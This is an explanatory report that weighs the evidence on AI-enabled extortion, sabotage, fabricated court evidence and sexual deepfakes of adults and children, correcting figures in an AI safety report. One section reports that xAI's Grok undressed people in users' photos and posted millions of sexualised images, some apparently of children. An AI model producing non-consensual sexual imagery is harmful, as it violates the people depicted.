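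The Australian survey suggests that fakes play a much larger role. Of the 220 victims, 41.4% (91 people, or 4.7% of everyone surveyed) said the material was digitally manipulated. But digital manipulation includes ordinary photo editing, and 71% of the victims had last experienced extortion more than a year before the survey, when AI tools were less capable. The participants also belonged to online panels that reward people for completing surveys, and Wolbers and colleagues caution against applying the results to all Australian adolescents.

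In the survey, sexual extortion was much more common among adolescents who had shared intimate material (25.1%) than among those who had never done so (6.1%). The cases in the second group are consistent with the warnings about fakes, which could explain some of them, but so could hacked accounts, secret recordings and empty threats.

NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of children in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024, but does not say how many involved AI. Most of the reports came from online platforms, and a 2024 US law widened what platforms must report, so part of the increase may reflect the new rules. NCMEC also counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, but it sorts them by how someone used AI, such as to alter an abuse image, and has no separate category for extortion.

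So the Report is still right that experts do not agree on how common AI-enabled extortion is. The newer data confirm that offenders use fakes against both adults and children, and provide a first national count of complaints that mention AI. But 2% and 41% cannot serve as the lower and upper limits of an estimate, because the first is a share of one year's complaints, and the second is a share of young people's experiences over their lifetimes and uses a broader definition of fakery.

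### Harm to victims

Blackmail over sexual images can cause severe harm even when victims pay nothing. Wolbers and colleagues cite a review of 12 studies of child victims, which found effects ranging from anxiety and shame to self-harm and suicide. Victims also lost friends and had trouble at school and at home. The Australian Institute of Criminology's summary of the review, *New research examines the impacts of sexual extortion on children under 18*, adds that some victims faced stalking, threats and physical assault.

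These findings concern sexual extortion in general, so they do not show whether a fake image does as much harm as a real one. At least one documented death involved a fake image. In February 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after a blackmailer demanded $3,000 and threatened to send an AI-generated nude image of him to his family and friends.

Victims have little time to find help because the crime happens so quickly. McNulty told Axios that extorting a teenager used to take days or even years but could now take hours, a change NCMEC first noticed in late 2023. AI may not be the main cause, since 46% of the Australian victims were first threatened within a day of first contact, whether or not the image was fake. Desai reports that many of the Canadian teenagers who contacted the tipline had paid. NCMEC advises children to get help before deciding whether to pay, because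 paying rarely ends the blackmail.

### Fake photos in sham kidnappings

In a "virtual" kidnapping, a criminal claims to hold someone who is safe and demands a ransom from the family. The caller who used the sobbing voice against Jennifer DeStefano tried this by phone. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes a version in which the criminal texts a relative, often threatens extreme violence, and sends a photo or video of the supposed captive, made by altering images found online.

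A close look at the picture often reveals mistakes, such as a missing tattoo or scar or the wrong body proportions. Some criminals send the picture in a message that soon disappears, so that relatives have little time to examine it. The FBI advises relatives to take a screenshot and try to reach the supposed captive before they consider paying.

That check doesn't help families searching for someone who really is missing. The FBI warns that scammers may contact people who post missing-person notices, and a fake photo could be the first apparent news those people have had in weeks.

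The alert gives no number of cases and describes the photos only as altered, without mentioning AI. The FBI's annual report lists the alert as further reading on AI-assisted crime, but some of the photos may have been made with ordinary editing software. The FBI's figure for "distress" scams doesn't show how common these altered photos are, because the agency describes those scams as using cloned voices.

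### Sabotage of a principal and a journalist

Extortion depends on keeping the fake private until the victim pays, but an offender who wants to damage someone's reputation publishes it immediately, and the harm begins before anyone can examine it.

In January 2024 a recording spread on social media that seemed to capture the principal of Pikesville High School, in Maryland, making offensive remarks. The school district put the principal on leave, and police guarded the principal's family home after threats. Three months later police arrested the school's athletic director, whom they accused of using AI to make the recording in retaliation for an inquiry into the use of school money. Forensic analysts had found signs that the recording was generated with AI and later edited. In April 2025 the athletic director entered a plea that accepted the evidence was strong but did not admit guilt, and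 was sentenced to four months in jail for disrupting school operations.

The recording did damage because it was plausible for long enough. Colleagues and parents knew the principal's voice, but knowing a voice offers limited protection against a good clone, and people listening to a short clip can't question the speaker.

Other campaigns aim to silence public figures. In 2018 anonymous attackers spread a fake pornographic video of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub and published her phone number. Ayyub went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and later wrote that she had become more cautious about posting opinions online. Proving the video fake could not undo the harm, because the humiliation and threats did not depend on everyone believing it.

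These cases show that people use synthetic content for sabotage, but not how often. The closest figure in the FBI's data is for harassment and stalking, where 763 of 21,557 complaints (3.5%) mention AI. That category also includes abuse that doesn't affect the victim's reputation, and it leaves out people who sued or complained to an employer or a platform instead of the FBI. The Report's conclusion about sabotage therefore still holds, as it does for extortion, but there is even less new evidence to test it.

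### Fabricated evidence in court

US federal courts set a low bar for showing that a recording is genuine. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party claims. The jury then decides how far to trust it. The rule also allows a witness who knows a person's voice to identify it on a recording, which is a weak safeguard against a good voice clone.

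In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a witness giving testimony. California judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice, blurred face and repeated expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake, and dismissed the case in September 2025. Such rulings cover only the fakes that somebody noticed, so we can infer little from them about how many better ones courts have accepted.

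The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered a stricter test, draft Rule 901(c). A party that challenges an item as an AI fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. If that party did so, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, partly because few deepfakes had come up in court. It did publish a proposed Rule 707, but that rule covers the reliability of evidence openly produced by machines, such as a software analysis, not disguised fakes.

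The opposite danger is that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla replied that Musk could not remember the details and was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. She called Tesla's argument deeply troubling because it would allow famous people to avoid responsibility for what they had really said.

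The first step of the draft rule would also guard against this tactic, because a lawyer could not force the other side to meet the stricter test just by pointing out that deepfakes exist.

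## How common are sexual deepfakes of adults, and whom do they harm?

Nobody has reliably counted the adults who appear in sexual deepfakes without their consent. The Report relies on a 2023 survey in ten countries, in which 2.2% of adults said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of them. Nearly all the sexual deepfakes that researchers find online show women, yet men in the survey were more likely than women to say they had been targets. The Report's other two figures are less useful because the 96% dates from 2019 and the 15% is a mistake. The survey cited for the 15% found that 18.8% of UK adults had seen deepfake pornography.

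### The 2019 count behind the 96% figure

Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019. Of these, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 96% of the total. The other 622 were on general video sites such as YouTube.

The search covered pornography more thoroughly than other material. The researchers found dedicated sites through Google and through links on deepfake forums, and counted the videos there. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" returned many videos about the technology, so they looked only at channels that published mainly deepfakes. They did not search Facebook or private messaging groups. If they missed 5,000 non-pornographic videos, for example, the true share of pornography was 71% (14,056 / 19,678). They may also have missed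 pornographic videos in closed groups, so the true share could be higher or lower than the one they reported.

The 96% figure leaves out still images. In the same summer, an app called DeepNude began turning photos of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creators withdrew it within days, but other people repackaged and sold it. The figure would not have included DeepNude's images or most of what nudify apps produce today.

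The 2019 share is too old to describe 2026, because both sexual and non-sexual deepfakes have become much easier to make. Many of the face-swapping programs available in 2019 required some programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor. Now anyone can produce a video by typing a description, and people do so for jokes and advertisements as well as pornography. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry report by Home Security Heroes that found 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, more than six times the number in Deeptrace's collection.

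All the pornographic videos that Deeptrace analysed on the five largest dedicated sites showed women. "We didn't find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man," Ajder says in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Of the people in the videos, 99% worked in entertainment, and South Korean pop singers made up a quarter. The researchers identified the women by looking up names from the video titles in Wikidata, an online database that mostly covers well-known people. This method could hardly identify private individuals, so the 99% probably overstates the share of entertainers.

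### Adults who have seen deepfake pornography

Sippy and colleagues surveyed 1,403 UK adults online in mid-2024, with a sample designed to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked participants whether they had personally encountered each of six kinds of deepfake. The survey described pornographic deepfakes as nude or sexually explicit images or videos of someone, created with AI and without that person's consent. Of the participants, 18.8% said they had encountered one, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

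The 15% is an average across three kinds of harmful deepfake: pornography (18.8%), fraud (9.0%), and other harmful material such as health misinformation (15.8%). The paper's abstract gives this average and lists pornography first, which may be why the Report presents the average as the figure for pornography alone.

Even the correct figure measures how many people say they have seen deepfake pornography, not the number of victims, and a few celebrity deepfakes could account for most of the sightings. Men and younger people were more likely to say they had seen it.

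People's memories of deepfakes can also be wrong. In the same survey, Sippy and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen specific political deepfakes, some of which the researchers had invented. On average, 9.1% said they had seen each real deepfake, and 3.5% said they had seen each invented one. The researchers used no such check for pornography, so some of the 18.8% may have misremembered. Other participants may have seen a sexual deepfake and taken it for real.

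The survey gives another reason to doubt that the 96% figure still holds. Almost half the participants (49.3%) had encountered deepfakes made for entertainment or education, more than twice as many as had encountered pornographic ones. These figures do not measure what share of all deepfake videos is pornographic.

The "8% create" in the paper's subtitle refers to the 8.1% of participants who had ever made a deepfake of any kind, for example by swapping a friend's face into a film scene. The survey did not ask how many had made sexual ones.

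### Adults who say they were targets

The 2.2% figure comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for the study in May and June 2023, with at least 1,600 in each of ten countries. The researchers asked about experiences since the age of 18.

| Country | Said they were targets | 95% confidence interval | Said they had done this to someone |
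|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.7% | 2.8% to 4.7% | 2.4% |
| South Korea | 3.1% | 2.3% to 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Mexico | 2.9% | 2.2% to 3.8% | 1.2% |
| United States | 2.3% | 1.6% to 3.1% | 2.6% |
| France | 1.6% | 1.1% to 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Spain | 1.4% | 0.9% to 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Denmark | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Netherlands | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Poland | 0.9% | 0.5% to 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Belgium | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.2% | 0.3% |

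The overall figure is weighted by population, so the United States influences it most. The simple average of the ten countries is 1.9%.

Australia's rate is about five times Belgium's, a gap too large to be due to chance alone. But people in some countries may be more willing to disclose such an experience, or more likely to recognise that the content was a deepfake. Umbach and colleagues also suspect that the people who agreed to take part in South Korea were not typical of the country.

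The Report treats the 2.2% as the share whose images someone had generated, but in the survey it includes three experiences, and some people reported more than one:

- 1.2% said someone had created deepfake pornography of them
- 1.3% said someone had posted or sent it
- 1.2% said someone had threatened to post or send it.

A posted fake must have been made, even if the victim doesn't know who made it, but someone who makes a threat may be bluffing. If the answers are accurate, between 1.3% and 2.2% of people have therefore had a fake made of them.

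The definition is also narrow. Umbach and colleagues first asked about digitally altered images in general, then whether the material was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. They therefore didn't count people who were unsure how a video was made, or people who appeared only in fake nude photos, which are the main product of nudify apps.

A 2019 survey by Asher Flynn and others, which Sippy and colleagues summarise, found a much higher rate using a broader definition that included ordinary photo editing. In that survey, 14.1% of people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand reported abuse with deepfake or digitally altered images. Umbach and colleagues found a rate of 3.7% four years later in Australia, the only country in both surveys, so most of the difference probably comes from the definition.

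Fakes are still a small part of sexual abuse involving intimate images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), another multinational survey report, found that almost a quarter of respondents had experienced some form of this abuse, such as someone filming them without consent or threatening to share a picture. The creation of altered images was the least common form.

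### What 2.2% would mean per million adults

If 2.2% of adults have been targets, that is 22,000 in every million, or between 18,000 and 26,000 given the survey's margin of error. National rates range from 7,000 per million in Belgium to 37,000 in Australia.

These numbers cover people's whole adult lives up to mid-2023, so they do not measure victims per year. They also cannot be applied to countries outside the survey, including the UK, because the ten surveyed countries differ too much from one another and most of the world's population lives in places unlike any of them.

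Small errors can greatly distort estimates of rare experiences. If 1% of people who had never been targets wrongly said they had, they would add nearly 10,000 false cases per million people. Umbach and colleagues removed respondents who rushed or failed other quality checks, and the follow-up questions would have filtered out some careless answers, but probably not all.

Other errors make the estimate too low. People can report only the fakes they know about, and many victims never find out. Some people make sexual deepfakes for their own gratification or to practise their skills, and have no reason to tell the person shown. Others exchange them in closed online groups. One Danish respondent wrote that it was hard not to wonder whether she had become a victim without knowing. Shame may also have kept some victims from answering or taking part at all.

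The survey is also more than three years old, so it predates the video generators of 2025 and much of the growth in easy-to-use image tools. The 22,000 is best treated as a rough figure for one kind of fake in 2023, and the number of adults shown in AI-made sexual images of any kind could be considerably higher.

### Why men report more than women

The survey behind the 2.2% does not bear out the Report's statement that intimate imagery overwhelmingly targets women and girls.

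| Experience with deepfake pornography | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Someone created it of them | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Someone threatened to share it | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Someone shared it | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The differences for creation and threats are statistically significant, while the difference for sharing could be due to chance. Men were also more than twice as likely as women to say they had created such material (1.5% and 0.6%).

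Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmail partly explains why their survey conflicts with Deeptrace's count. Some earlier studies found that men experience sextortion more often than women, and a blackmailer's fake may never appear on a public website. Famous women, who dominate those websites, are also unlikely to answer an online survey.

Differences in awareness may also have raised men's reported rate relative to women's, although the survey cannot show by how much. Blackmail victims learn that a fake exists because the blackmailer has to tell them, whereas a woman may never find out that a colleague has posted a fake of her in a closed group. Men in the survey were also nearly twice as likely as women to be quite familiar with deepfake pornography, so they may have been more likely to call an altered video a deepfake.

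The Report's statement therefore holds for the sexual deepfakes that people publish, and research on the tools shows that it also holds for the ones they set out to make. The evidence is weaker for extending it to every threat or private fake. Even if men and women were targeted equally often, they would not necessarily be harmed equally. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which men and women reported image-based abuse about equally often but were affected differently.

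### The market for nudify apps

The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report says that 19 of the 20 popular nudify websites Gibson and colleagues examined specialise in undressing women. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes the Gibson study as the first systematic audit of businesses that sell the whole nudification process as a service.

DeepNude, an early version of the business, was free to download, but a large watermark covered the result until the user paid $50. After the creators withdrew it, two new websites offered what they called an improved version, at prices from $1 a photo to $20 a month. The creators then sold the original for $30,000, less than a month after launching it.

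*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the companies that nudify sellers depend on. Search engines, app stores and advertising platforms help customers find the services, developer platforms and other suppliers keep them running, and payment processors collect the money. Most of these companies also serve ordinary businesses. A seller can therefore reach customers without building much technology, but can lose that access if a few large companies refuse to deal with it.

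The focus on women is sometimes built into the software as well as the marketing. DeepNude's developers had trained it only on pictures of women, so it could not create nude images of men. The figure of 19 out of 20 is a share of websites, so it does not measure how many customers they have, how many images they produce, or how many people appear in those images.

### Image models of particular people

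Some people adapt open-weight image models to depict a specific real person, then share the adapted models for others to download. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched a popular model-sharing website for adapted models tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

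The researchers then manually examined a separate set of models from two websites and identified 2,083 that depicted real people. Of these, 96% depicted women, the same figure as Deeptrace's but only by coincidence. On the site with most of the models, versions depicting women accounted for 98% of the downloads.

Some of these women are not famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models, which anyone can download, had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

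It is harder to tell how many of these models people use to make sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, and judged the models' purpose from their names, tags and descriptions. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". The website prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid explicit tags. Of the 2,083 models in the second set, 257 (12%) also met the researchers' criteria for sexual content, mostly because the person depicted works in pornography.

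The number of downloads doesn't measure how many images people made. Someone who downloads a model might never use it or might produce thousands of pictures with it, and some of those pictures will be harmless. The study also leaves out models that people exchange privately.

Money seems to matter much less here than in the nudify business. Tips to the makers of the "Celebrity" models totaled about $1,500. Almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, but a single user had shared 975, so removing a few very active accounts could have a noticeable effect.

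### Sexualised images made with Grok

Users have to seek out nudify apps and adapted models, but in the winter of 2025–26 a similar ability appeared inside X, a major social network. Elon Musk's company xAI had built its chatbot Grok into X, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X, and used AI to help classify them.

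A total of 3 million implies that about 65% of the images were sexualised. With a sample this large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The total depends far more on what CCDH counted as sexualised. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, the category covered people in sexual positions, images with bodily fluids, and people in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, which could include ordinary beach pictures.

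CCDH also did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some of the images may have shown invented people or users who had asked for pictures of themselves. Musk reposted a picture of himself in a bikini. MLex's headline calls all 3 million images "deepfakes", but CCDH's method can't show that they all were. One person may also appear in many images.

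Even so, if only 1% of the images showed a real person without consent, that would be 30,000 images in 11 days. The estimate also leaves out anything people made privately in Grok's separate app. CCDH found musicians, actors and politicians among the people depicted, and other users had uploaded photos of private individuals.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. Further restrictions followed after Keir Starmer, then the UK prime minister, called the situation disgusting and shameful, according to *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the main restriction on X to 14 January, but says the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people in images.

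Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that on 22 January the UK government was still pressing X to "ensure full compliance with UK law". By then the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation of X, and the European Commission opened its own later that month.

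The episode is strong evidence that easy access increases the number of sexualised images. Grok's users did not need special software or a disreputable website. They could also reply to a woman's post, so she and her followers saw the result.

### Effects on victims

Intimate image abuse can damage victims' mental health and careers and make them withdraw from other people, online and offline, according to research cited by Umbach and colleagues. When victims such as the journalist Rana Ayyub become wary of speaking publicly, the public also loses their contributions. *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) treats this abuse as a growing form of gender-based violence.

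As with sextortion, most research on harm covers real and fake images together, but there are reasons to expect fake images to cause much of the same harm as real ones. People who know an image is fake have still seen it, and copies can resurface years later, when the victim applies for a job or meets someone new.

Umbach and colleagues think that people may blame victims less as they realise that avoiding intimate pictures is no protection against fakes.

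### Abuse by partners

The Report gives no figure for how often people use sexual deepfakes to abuse their partners, but it says the victims are disproportionately women. One of the two works it cites for this is a 2019 law article, which predates today's image generators.

Unlike a stranger, an abusive partner usually has plenty of photographs of the victim and knows which relatives, friends or employers to send a fake to. A partner's threat is also more believable when the victim knows that real intimate pictures exist, because outsiders would find it hard to tell which images were real. A partner who has no such pictures can make fake ones with a nudify app.

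None of the three studies behind the Report's main figures measured people's motives for making or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues came closest, but some of the threats they recorded may have come from partners and others from blackmailers abroad. Victims in these two situations need different help, since they can block a stranger's account but may share a home or children with a partner.

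### Public attitudes

Most people disapprove of sexual deepfakes, but they judge some actions more harshly than others. Umbach and colleagues explained deepfake pornography to all their respondents and asked them to rate whether various actions should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than watching one, and sharing real intimate images scored 0.27 higher than sharing fakes. Whether the victim was a celebrity made almost no difference.

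Respondents also rated how much they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a fake video of them without permission. The typical answer in every country was 1 on a seven-point scale, meaning strong disagreement. Men were more lenient than women about every action involving deepfakes.

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 people in the US how they would feel about deepfakes of themselves. Most opposed anyone making such material without their consent, and opposed sharing it even more strongly, especially if it was sexual. Some found seeking it out more acceptable.

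People also admit to watching more often than to any other behaviour. In the ten-country survey, 6.2% of adults said they had watched deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9% had watched it of ordinary people, while only 1.0% said they had made any. Men were about three and a half times as likely as women to have watched deepfakes of celebrities. The real shares of viewers are probably higher, because Umbach and colleagues asked only the 28% of respondents who already knew something about the subject whether they had watched any, and some of them may not have wanted to admit it.

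Umbach and colleagues also invited written comments and sorted 1,296 of them by theme. About 43% condemned deepfake pornography, and only 4% blamed the victims. These percentages are much less reliable than the survey answers, because few respondents left a comment and the two researchers who sorted the comments agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

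## What is known about AI-generated sexual images of children?

AI-generated material is still a small part of the child sexual abuse imagery that hotlines find, but surveys suggest that it affects far more children than hotlines hear about. Published totals range from 275 to 1.5 million because some organisations count identified victims and others count files, reports or children. The largest total consists mostly of one company's reports about abuse images in its AI training data.

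### Surveys of children

At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had pictures of themselves turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, according to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’*. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, did the study with INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT. The figure comes from a survey for Disrupting Harm, a continuing research project, according to UNICEF USA. UNICEF says the children "disclosed" the abuse, but 1.2 million must be a projection from a much smaller number of interviews.

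In some of the 11 countries, the rate was 1 in 25 children. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) wrongly gives this as the rate for all 11 together.

In the US, 1 in 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 (about 6%) say they have been victims of deepfake nudes. The conference paper *Position* (2026) cites this figure from Thorn, a US child-safety organisation. This share is higher than the 2.2% of adults in the ten-country survey, but the two surveys covered different countries and age groups.

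*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites another Thorn survey, in which one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. This figure does not measure how many minors make such images or are victims of them, because hundreds of pupils may hear about a single incident.

Surveys can find victims who never told an adult or contacted a hotline, but surveys of children have the same weaknesses as the adult survey, including careless answers and victims who don't know that a fake of them exists.

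### Files, reports and web pages

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026).

The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on the unit:

- The number of files rose by 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).
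- The number of reports containing such files rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).
- The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, an increase of more than 26,000%.

A 14% rise in 2025 implies that the IWF found about 7,000 files in 2024, nearly all of them stills. The number of stills therefore fell by about a third in 2025, to roughly 4,600, and videos account for the whole increase. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 stills in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

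The IWF also found 210 web pages with AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, according to The Japan Times. One page can hold a single picture or hundreds of videos.

AI-generated material remains a small share of the total by any of these measures. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and the 491 reports are about 0.2% of them. The share is larger for videos, at about 5% of the 63,682 videos in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

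The real share could be higher. Analysts record a file as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may be counting some convincing fakes as photographs. The IWF also cannot see what people keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted services.

None of these figures counts the children depicted. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. Where analysts recorded the child's sex, girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images in 2025.

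Under-18s in the UK can use Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, to have sexual images of themselves blocked or taken down. In 2025, 397 of their 1,894 reports (21%) included at least one image that the child believed was fake. Another 420 such reports arrived in the first six months of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the imagery was illegal in 221 of the reports from 2025 and 268 of those from 2026.

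Each of these reports comes from a child who has asked for help. But the child decides whether to label an image "fake", and the label includes ordinary photo editing. The service introduced the option only in 2025, so some of the increase may come from children becoming more aware of it.

### How one company changed the American total

US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC.

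Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning material collected for training AI models and finding suspected abuse images in it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says these submissions contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Amazon and all its subsidiaries made only 64,195 reports of any kind in 2024. "This is really an outlier," NCMEC's Fallon McNulty says in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

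Amazon's scans looked for known abuse images, so its reports are not evidence that people used AI to make new ones. The company said it takes a deliberately cautious approach to scanning and knows of no case in which its models generated such material, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

The reporting form contributed to the confusion. A company ticks the same box for an old photograph found in training data, a user's written request for abuse images, and a newly generated image. Stanford CIS, a law school centre for research on the internet, argues that the form needs to change. In the first half of 2025, nearly 80% of the reports labelled as AI-related involved no AI-generated abuse imagery, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*.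 For months, news coverage had treated the total number of these reports as a measure of AI-generated material.

Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 AI-related reports for 2025. More than 182,000 of these concerned people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. Most seem to have been attempts, because NCMEC puts only about 7,000 reports in its separate category for users who generated or possessed such material. Safeguards will have blocked some of the attempts. Companies that monitor their users closely will also report more attempts, and the reports don't cover what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

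NCMEC's count of files comes closer to measuring the material itself. Since 2023, NCMEC has classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material, equal to about 1% of the files of all kinds that its staff labelled in 2025 alone. It also knows of more than 275 identified victims, which is a minimum because it excludes children nobody has identified.

| Organisation | What it counts | Period | Number |
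|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries, projected from a survey | One year | At least 1.2 million |
| IWF | AI-generated images and videos confirmed as illegal | 2025 | 8,029 |
| IWF | Reports containing such files | 2025 | 491 |
| IWF | AI-generated still images only | January to June 2026 | 6,310 |
| IWF | Reports from UK children about suspected fakes of themselves | January to June 2026 | 420 |
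| NCMEC | Reports with any link to generative AI | 2025 | 1.5 million |
| NCMEC | Reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated material | 2025 | More than 182,000 |
| NCMEC | Files classed as AI-generated abuse material | Since 2023 | More than 158,000 |
| NCMEC | Identified victims | Since 2023 | More than 275 |

### Abuse images in a public training dataset

Abuse images had been found in training data before Amazon's discovery. Bengio and colleagues cite *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), in which Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images. Parts of the dataset had been used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators.

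LAION-5B lists web links to pictures, with captions, but does not contain the pictures. Thiel compared the linked pictures with lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, that child-protection organisations keep of known abuse images. One kind of hash matches only exact copies, while another also matches resized or slightly altered copies. Thiel then used software to look for similar pictures that were not on the lists.

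The search found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images, according to Fortune (2023). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other organisations helped identify the illegal material, and the researchers reported the links to police. At least 1,008 images were confirmed, so the Report's "hundreds" is slightly too low. The true number in the dataset was probably higher, because unlisted images are harder to find than listed ones.

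LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it offline. In 2024 it published a cleaned version with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on the old version.

Thiel's study shows that the dataset contained the images, but not how much they affected what the models can produce. Even 3,200 images are fewer than one in a million in a dataset of this size. Researchers had assumed that image generators could produce abuse imagery without being trained on any, and the discovery does not rule that out. But each confirmed image records a real child's abuse, and developers used these images in a commercial technology without checking them.

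### Pupils who target classmates

Some of the people who make these images are children. In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a nudify app on ordinary photographs of girls they knew and shared the results in messaging groups, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). Twenty girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures. That October, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. In Romania, a pupil used similar software on 11 classmates.

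The largest known case was in South Korea in 2024, when networks on Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes. The IWF says the networks covered more than 200 schools, universities and the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Because the victims include many adults, the episode cannot be counted entirely as child abuse.

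These cases show that the abuse happens in several countries and that most of the known victims are girls, but not how many schools it affects. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu tried to find out in a 2025 Stanford study, interviewing 52 people, including teachers, platform staff, police, legislators and victims, and examining documents from four public school districts. They concluded that it was unclear how common nudify apps were among pupils, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

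Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, also says the problem did not yet seem to have overwhelmed schools. This is hard to reconcile with Thorn's survey. At the survey's rate of 1 in 17 teenagers, a school with 1,000 pupils would have nearly 60 victims. Many pupils may not tell their teachers, strangers may have made some of the fakes, and the survey may overstate the rate. Interviews with 52 people cannot show which explanation matters most.

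Better figures are hard to collect because the images circulate in private chats and because victims and institutions are often reluctant to report them, as with fraud.

### How schools have responded

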